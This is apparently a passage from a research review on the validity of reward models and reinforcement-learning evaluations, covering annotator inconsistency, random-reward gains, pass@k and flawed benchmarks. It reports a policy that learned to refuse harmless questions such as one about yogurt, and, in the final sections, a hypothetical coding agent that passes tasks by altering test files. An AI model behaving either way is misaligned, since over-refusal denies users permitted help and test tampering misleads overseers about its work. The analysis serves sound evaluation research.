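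The researchers distinguish four types of response. The examples in the table are PRISM ratings, on a scale of 1 to 100, from people who rated the same answer more than once. The last column shows how the researchers classified the 44 cases in which two ratings of an identical answer differed by at least 15 points.

| Type of response | Example | Ratings | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no preference but answers anyway | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
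| Constructed preference: the annotator forms a view on the spot, from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact: the annotator misreads the task or the answer | A reply that only repeats the question | 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference, here one that hasn't settled | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection | 63, 85 | 1 |

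Ghafouri and colleagues would have developers treat each type differently. Developers would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and repair the task where it causes artefacts. Only genuine preferences would go into training as they are.

The researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases can't show how common each type is in ordinary data. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could have a real preference about the content. PRISM users rated several answers side by side, so a rating may also depend on the alternatives. The same greeting might get 100 beside a broken reply and 50 beside a warmer one, even if the person's taste hadn't changed.

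To identify the types in new data, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency:

- Over time: does the annotator give the same answer when the item comes back later?
- Across wordings: does the answer survive a change of phrasing that leaves the meaning alone?
- Across orders: does the annotator choose the same answer when the two swap places?
- Across items: does the annotator take a similar position on different questions about the same value?

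The first test is cheap. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. For pairwise choices, the result is also easy to interpret. If 40% of an annotator's choices are coin flips and the rest never change, the annotator will repeat 80% of choices, since half of the coin flips match by chance.

Annotators can be consistent without judging the intended quality. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, but a reward model trained on all three will blend these qualities into one helpfulness score. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criterion, or checking statistically whether the same item works differently in different groups.

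The test of wording used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average barely moved (48.2 and 49.3). For the reactor prompts, 24% changed by that much, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Collecting more ratings would cancel out the inconsistency for the software question but not for the reactor prompts, because the change in wording there lowered ratings overall.

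The paper reports that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority view, counting ratings above 50 as "harmful". They compared draws from all annotators with draws from only the more consistent half or only the less consistent half. The appendix reports flips on 17 prompts for the more consistent half and 11 for the less consistent half, but doesn't show how these counts produce the 18.6% figure.

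The researchers measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. They did not use repeated ratings. By this measure, someone who rates five prompts about privacy at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 will look less consistent than someone who rates all five near 100, even though the first person may be carefully separating mild cases from serious ones.

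This may also help explain why the more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average, since ratings near the top of the scale have little room to vary. The 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves, although the paper describes it as the shift caused by filtering. If the halves are equal in size, removing one would shift the overall average by about 6.6 points. Removing a random half of the annotators would also cause some flips, because almost any change can reverse the majority on a closely divided prompt.

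These results also do not carry over directly to preference pairs, because they concern ratings of how harmful a prompt is, not choices between two answers. One person might rate the harmfulness of two answers at 40 and 30, while another rates them at 70 and 60. Their ratings fall on opposite sides of a cut-off at 50, but they agree on which answer is worse. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality are probably valid, and that their concern is greatest for abstract, unfamiliar or value-laden questions. They also leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators leads to better reward models.

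A low loss is some evidence against non-attitudes, which produce random labels. Each random label adds at least 0.693 to the expected total loss, so an expected loss of 0.35 per pair on new pairs means that at most about half of the labels are random. A low loss doesn't limit the share of labels that depend on wording, layout or a misunderstood criterion, because a reward model can learn to predict those.

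### A reward for refusing to discuss yogurt

Lee, Cho and Park (2026) describe a score that did not behave as its name suggested in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to balance several qualities according to weights in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The harmlessness reward came from a small reward model trained on the harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF.

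When the weight on harmlessness was high, the policy refused harmless questions, including "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training reward favoured these refusals, but another harmlessness model, which Lee and colleagues had not used in training, penalised them. The problem affected every training method they compared on HH-RLHF.

They say the score for such a refusal changes sign from one reward model to the other. A sign alone means little, because the zero point for each question is arbitrary. Comparing average scores over the same set of questions is more informative, because the arbitrary constants cancel. As the weight on harmlessness rose past the middle of the range, the second model's average harmlessness scores got worse, as did a separate model's average helpfulness scores. This decline reflects changes in the answers.

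The training data are a likely cause. HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs come from conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, so a refusal is often the better reply. A reward model that learned only to recognise refusals could have a low loss on these pairs, but it would also favour refusing a harmless request to discuss yogurt. Lee and colleagues did not see this problem on BeaverTails, a dataset whose prompts are harmful and usually call for a refusal.

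In the same paper, the harmlessness and helpfulness rewards put only 26% of HH-RLHF pairs in the same order on answers from a model trained for neither quality, when chance would give 50%. This could be because the two qualities conflict on dangerous questions, where a detailed answer does more harm, or because the harmlessness score falls whenever an answer contains information. Reporting agreement separately for dangerous and harmless questions would help distinguish these explanations.

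When two scores for the same quality disagree, either at least one is wrong or they measure different things under the same name. The disagreement alone doesn't show which. Here we can tell that the training reward is faulty because we know, independently of both scores, that facts about yogurt are safe to share.

The second reward model isn't clearly right either. Refusing to discuss yogurt is unhelpful but harmless, so a strict measure of harm would score the refusal and a good answer about equally. The second model penalises the refusal, so it may be measuring overall quality, which may be the better thing to reward but isn't harmlessness in the strict sense.

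Even if the two models had agreed, both could have been wrong, since models trained on similar data can make the same mistake. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) makes this point about panels of language-model judges, which can agree closely because they share a bias. It proposes testing the judges on answers whose correct order is known in advance. The researchers gave one language model five sets of instructions, each designed to produce a known kind of behaviour, and checked whether the scoring criteria ranked the results as expected.

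A developer could test a harmlessness reward in the same way with two sets of questions, one dangerous and one harmless. The reward should score a refusal well above an answer that helps someone do harm when the question is dangerous, and give a refusal and a good answer nearly the same score when the question is harmless. The training reward in the yogurt case would probably pass on the dangerous questions and fail on the harmless ones, and adding more pairs about dangerous requests would not reveal the failure.

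### Methods from research on evaluation metrics

Researchers who evaluate machine translation and summaries have faced these problems for decades. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do the same job, since each takes a text and returns a judgment of its quality. Developers use metrics to monitor a model and reward models to train it. Yet he found that less than 10% of the papers cited in the two fields come from the other field.

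To show the drawbacks of this separation, he ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on a recent test of how well reward models pick which of two translations people rated higher. On difficult translations from English into German and Chinese, CometKiwi averaged 77%, against 70.5% for GPT-4o and 74% for Aya Expanse, a model with 32 billion parameters. On translations into English, it scored 59%, well below both. A small, specialised model that is the better measure for one use can therefore be worse for a closely related one.

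In his second experiment, he asked language models whether a summary's claims could be traced to the source article. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, compared with 73% for human raters. The language models he tested matched the human labels only 70% to 74% of the time. The two models evidently applied similar criteria, which is good for reliability, but their agreement was a poor indicator of how well they matched the human labels.

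Gehrmann recommends several practices that developers of reward models could adopt:

- Define each quality narrowly and write the definition down. "Every claim appears in the source" is easier to check than "good".
- Build diagnostic test sets around suspected shortcuts, as RM-Bench does for length and formatting.
- Check calibration as well as accuracy, particularly where training uses the size of score differences.
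- Test the kind of decision the score will support. Ranking two answers and ranking two systems are different tasks.

The last of these can change the verdict on a reward model. Suppose a reward model picks the better of two systems' answers on 55% of prompts, with independent errors. Over 1,000 prompts, the better system will win the majority more than 99.9% of the time, so the reward model is good for comparing the systems. But it is barely better than chance for choosing which of two drafts to send to a tenant. The comparison between systems also depends on the errors being independent. If the worse system writes longer answers and the reward model favours length, more prompts will only make the wrong result look more certain.

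Gehrmann doesn't want the two fields to merge completely, because a metric that developers also train against stops being an independent check. He also points out that what counts as a good refusal depends on an organisation's policies and users, so a reward model suited to one product may do badly on a public benchmark and still be valid for that product.

### When predicting labels is enough

Someone might object that these requirements are too strict. On a deflationary view, a reward model only predicts labels, so a low loss on new pairs is enough to validate it, without settling the philosophical question of what helpfulness really is.

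This view has a respectable basis in measurement theory. Cronbach and Meehl describe studies in which the investigator mainly wants to predict a criterion, so comparing the test with an independent measure of that criterion is enough. When the criterion is what a group of annotators will choose, held-out labels from those annotators are the right comparison.

Suppose the housing charity has paid ten annotators to compare 5,000 pairs of drafts and wants to predict what they would choose on 50,000 more. To check the predictions, it only needs to measure their accuracy on a random sample of the new pairs. If 80% is good enough, it could even use the word-counting program from the first example. Because the charity needs to claim only that the predictions are accurate, it doesn't matter why the program prefers an answer, or whether a generative reward model gives unsound reasons for a correct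 verdict.

The view fails when someone describes the prediction as a fact about quality or harm. In the yogurt case, a developer could truthfully report that the policy's harmlessness reward had risen, but to report that the policy had become safer, they would need evidence that refusing ordinary questions prevents harm. Even a claim of "twice as large an improvement in harmlessness" would go too far, because the size of a score difference depends on the assumed model of choice.

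Researchers can define "helpful" as "what these annotators would choose", provided they give the definition along with the term. Held-out labels on the new model's answers can then support the claim that these annotators would choose those answers 60% of the time. But a tenant who reads that the new model is more helpful will take it to mean that the advice is more likely to solve a housing problem, and the annotators' choices alone can't support that.

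In Gehrmann's experiment with summaries, a metric trained on human labels from the same dataset correlated with those labels at 0.59, compared with at most 0.50 for the language models. The trained metric is clearly better at predicting the labels, but not necessarily at tracing claims to an article. It may have learned to check claims more carefully, or it may have learned habits of the raters that have nothing to do with the article, a possibility Gehrmann also allows for. Experts with plenty of time could settle this by checking the summaries on which the metric and the language models disagree.

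In a more practical form of the deflationary view, the reward model is only a tool, and developers don't need to know what it measured if tests show that the finished policy gives better answers. This is reasonable when the final test is independent of the reward and covers the uses that matter. The five tests in the table then apply to the final evaluation instead of the reward. If that evaluation consists of more votes from similar annotators, it may favor the same mistakes that training did. If Lee and colleagues had judged harmlessness only by the reward they trained on, refusing to discuss yogurt would have counted as an improvement.

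## Why a valid reward and a capable model are separate claims

Suppose a developer announces that reinforcement learning has improved a model's mathematics, citing a rise in its average reward on new problems from 0.5 to 0.7. The announcement combines three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The reward measures mathematical correctness | Comparisons of the reward with checked solutions, including for answers that only look right |
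| The trained policy scores higher on the reward | The average reward on new prompts before and after training |
| The policy can solve problems that it couldn't solve before | A test independent of the reward, with the same prompts and number of attempts before and after training |

A low pairwise preference loss is evidence only for the claim that the reward is valid, and it is partial evidence. To show that the policy scores higher, the developer only has to score answers from the old and new versions. Most readers will assume that the developer has also shown a gain in capability, which takes the most work to establish.

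### Four combinations

A reward can be valid or invalid, and a policy can gain a capability or not. The table gives a case for each combination.

| | Capability gained | No capability gained |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reward | Rewarding correct answers to new arithmetic problems | Using an accurate reward model to pick the best of eight answers |
| Invalid reward | Rewarding answers at random, in some training runs | Rewarding wrong answers to new arithmetic problems |

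Both arithmetic cases come from *Reasoning or Memorization?* by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They wrote a program that builds problems from random numbers and operations, so the problems could not have been in the training data of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. The model improved steadily when they rewarded correct answers, passing what they took to be its ceiling before this training, but quickly lost much of its ability when they rewarded wrong ones.

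Best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged. If the policy solves a problem in 20% of attempts and the reward model always recognises a correct solution, the best of eight answers will be correct 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). The reward is valid and users get much better answers, but the policy can't write anything it couldn't write before. A claim about capability should therefore specify whether it describes the policy alone or the policy combined with the reward model.

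The case of random rewards is harder to classify, because researchers disagree about what the models gained.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the usual reward for correct answers and with several substitutes. The table shows the gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from a starting accuracy of 49.4%.

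| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer that the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| The same, using only problems where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A reward assigned by coin flip doesn't measure correctness, but it produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. A developer who tried a new reward on this model and saw accuracy rise by 20 points would therefore have no evidence that the reward was valid. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with a meaningless reward as a control.

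General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the substitute rewards, but OLMo2-7B, an open model from another developer, improved substantially only when correct answers earned the reward. Llama models improved little or got worse with the meaningless rewards.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the Qwen gain to a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the model had used code on every problem and been no more or less accurate with it than before, its score would have risen from 49.4% to 60.9%, which is over half of the gain from random rewards.

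A change of prompt had a similar effect without any training. Making the Qwen model begin each answer by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy to 64.4%, but the same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code isn't the full explanation, because rewarding wrong answers still improved the Qwen model's MATH-500 score when only answers without Python could earn the reward.

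Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping explains why random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction. They used GRPO, a policy gradient method. Under such methods, random rewards fall above and below the average equally often, so their effects should cancel out. Clipping limits how much an update can raise a word's probability relative to its current value. With a limit of 20%, a word's probability can rise from 0.50 to 0.60, but only from 0.010 to 0.012. Words that were already likely can therefore gain more, which may strengthen the model's existing tendencies. Without clipping, some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

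### Disputes over the random-reward result

One objection is that the reported starting accuracy was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning, including the one by Shao and colleagues, and found that most had underreported the untrained models' accuracy. They argue that better prompts and answer formats could produce the same gains without training. The Python prompt result supports their argument. If the starting accuracy is the 64.4% reached with that prompt instead of 49.4%, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.4.

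Another objection is that the model had already seen the test. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The corresponding rates for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero on problems published after the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this into the hypothesis that training on meaningless rewards leads the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

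Shao and colleagues' results fit this objection. The substitute rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points on the 2025 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. Those problems were written after the models' training data. Wu and colleagues found no reliable gain from random rewards on their newly generated arithmetic problems.

But memorised answers can't easily explain the similar gains that Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in other model families, including Llama, in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They also calculate that clipping has too small an effect to teach a model anything by itself. In their account, random rewards do less damage to strong models because these write fewer wrong answers that could earn a reward by luck. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that meaningless rewards helped a Llama model on two types of reasoning task, even though the model almost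 never wrote code on them. The paper's explanation is that such rewards help when a model can already do the task given enough attempts.

The training algorithm also affects performance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards left performance flat with some algorithms, as one would expect, but could raise or lower it considerably with GRPO and PPO.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the gains depend on the model being trained or only on the answers it trains on. They took two saved versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and one from soon after the switch to more carefully selected data. Both versions trained on the same sets of answers with the same random rewards. The test problems were synthetic, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. Each row of the table covers 16 runs.

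| Who wrote the answers | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain in points | Accuracy in best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities that a model has but rarely uses.

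The best runs should be interpreted cautiously because identifying them requires the correct answers, and the random rewards carried no information about correctness. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the question as open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues write that gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Whether one agrees depends on which conditions are part of the definition of capability. With the original prompt, the Qwen model became much better at solving MATH-500 problems in one attempt, but it would have gained much less with a prompt that already led it to use code.

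### Better selection or new capability

Changing the number of attempts can help distinguish a new capability from more frequent use of an old one. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the average of this chance over a set of problems. Unlike best-of-n, it counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, even if no reward model would have picked that attempt.

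In the invented example below, a developer tests a model on 100 problems and then trains it in two ways. The first three rows show the chance of solving a problem in one attempt.

| | Before training | After training A | After training B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 easy problems | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| 30 hard problems | 2% | 0% | 10% |
| 30 very hard problems | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Average for one attempt (pass@1) | 20.6% | 36% | 36% |
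| Solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) | 69.8% | 40% | 100% |

Both kinds of training raise pass@1 to 36%, so pass@1 alone doesn't show how they differ. Training A makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but the model can no longer solve the hard ones. Training B lets it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% interval), so a measured zero doesn't prove inability. More attempts also make a lucky guess more likely. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random has a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts.

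### Evidence from models trained to reason

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for open models trained with rewards for correct answers to mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

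The original models could solve almost all the problems that the trained models could. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made correct solutions more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. A model trained on solutions written by a stronger model did better than the original at every number of attempts, so the test can detect when a model gains a broader range of abilities.

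Lucky guessing probably doesn't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had solved 25 of them, and for 24 it had produced at least one valid solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works. They also claim that the trained model's solutions were already likely under the original model, but the evidence for this is weaker because the analysis covers only two problems.

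Later work disputes how general the finding is. Wu and colleagues' model passed its estimated ceiling when they rewarded correct answers to arithmetic problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum, usually from easier problems to harder ones, can also take a model beyond its original capacity. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time and leave open whether much longer training would change the result.

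Mao and colleagues give another reason not to equate a model's current performance with its potential. Two saved versions of OLMo-2 both solved 3.5% of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same training on correct rewards, the best run from one version reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%.

Better selection can also amount to a new capability on longer tasks. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and training raises the chance of success at each step from 50% to 90%, the chance of completing the task rises from 0.1% to 35%. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the user now has a model that can often complete the whole task instead of one that almost never can. A model with low pass@1 and high pass@256 is of little use to someone who can't check 256 answers. Anyone claiming a new capability should therefore state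 how many attempts the model gets and who or what picks out the successful one.

### Preference rankings as evidence of capability

A high rank on a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena is good evidence that its voters prefer a model's answers to their own prompts, but weak evidence of how hard a problem the model can solve.

Suppose models X and Y can both answer 90% of the prompts that visitors submit, and only X can answer the other 10%. Voters prefer Y's friendlier answers 55% of the time on the shared prompts, and prefer X's answers 80% of the time on the rest. X wins 0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 80% = 48.5% of all comparisons, so Y ranks higher even though X can answer more of the prompts. A separate ranking for difficult prompts would show X's advantage if voters could recognise its correct answers.

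A model can also rise in such a ranking by using its existing abilities more consistently. This could explain all the gains voters saw in the experiment by Frick and colleagues, because those models trained only on answers the original model had written.

Rankings also depend on which results developers choose to publish. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites research showing that selective reporting of commercial models' results distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena. This can happen even when every vote is genuine, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, each with a standard error of 10 points, and publishes only the best score, that score will be about 15 points too high on average. On the usual scale, a 15-point lead implies winning 52% of comparisons,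 and a lead of that size is enough to reorder closely matched models.

### Capability tests need validity too

Unlike preference votes, a test with correct answers doesn't depend on voters' tastes, but its score still needs to be interpreted. Kearns argues that researchers often treat a benchmark score as if it were the capability itself. A model can do well on a mathematics benchmark because it saw the problems in training, and small changes, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, can shift its score considerably. Some benchmarks also have errors in their answer keys.

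Kearns proposes estimating capabilities from many benchmarks together, using methods that psychologists developed for human abilities. Applied directly to language models, those methods tend to find one dominant "ability" that mostly reflects model size. His alternative assumes that size influences a model's capabilities and that these influence its scores, and it allows for measurement error. It predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than the method he compared it with.

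Adding benchmarks helps less when their errors have a common cause, such as memorized problems. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when shown part of a problem, could reproduce the rest exactly for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, 42.2% of problems from the AMC mathematics competition, and 20% of those from the 2024 AIME. Averaging the model's scores on the three benchmarks would give a more stable estimate, but it would still overstate how well the model solves unfamiliar problems.

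*Measurement Without Validity* also cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. An agent that passed 50% might therefore have passed only 12% by doing something useful. Running a do-nothing agent as a control would reveal this, just as training with random rewards can reveal when a gain doesn't depend on the reward.

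Some of these benchmarks also use a language model to play the customer. The same paper reports that success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. If a developer changes that model between tests of two versions of an agent, a 5-point gain may be due entirely to that change.

### Exploiting a faulty reward can take skill

A do-nothing agent needs no ability to exploit a faulty test, but other exploits require a good deal. Suppose a programming agent earns a reward when its program passes a set of tests, and the test files are on the same computer. To cheat, the agent has to find the files, work out how the tests work, and change them without causing an error. A high reward would then be poor evidence that the agent had solved the assigned problem, but the cheating would show that it could carry out a fairly complicated task.

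An agent's score can depend heavily on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose the agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 35 honestly, passes 60 by altering the tests and fails 5. It scores 95% if evaluators count the 60 as passes and 35% if they count them as failures.

| How evaluators count the 60 altered tests | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As successes | 95% |
| As failures | 35% |
| Left out | 87.5% (35 of 40) |

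None of these figures is a sound estimate of how many tasks the agent can solve. Counting the tasks with altered tests as successes gives the agent credit for programs that may not work. Counting them as failures assumes the agent couldn't have solved them honestly, when it may have found cheating easier. Leaving them out assumes they were as easy as the other 40, but agents may cheat mostly on hard tasks. To get a sound estimate, the evaluators would have to protect the test files and run the 60 tasks again.

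A lack of cheating is also ambiguous evidence about the reward. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a policy can't exploit an error in the reward if it is too weak to produce the behaviour that triggers it. In one experiment the review describes, Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting a faulty reward even after the researchers had primed it to do so, while Qwen models of similar size did not. The same reward can therefore appear valid throughout a weak policy's training and fail with a stronger one. Developers who reuse a reward for a more capable model need to retest it on that model's answers.
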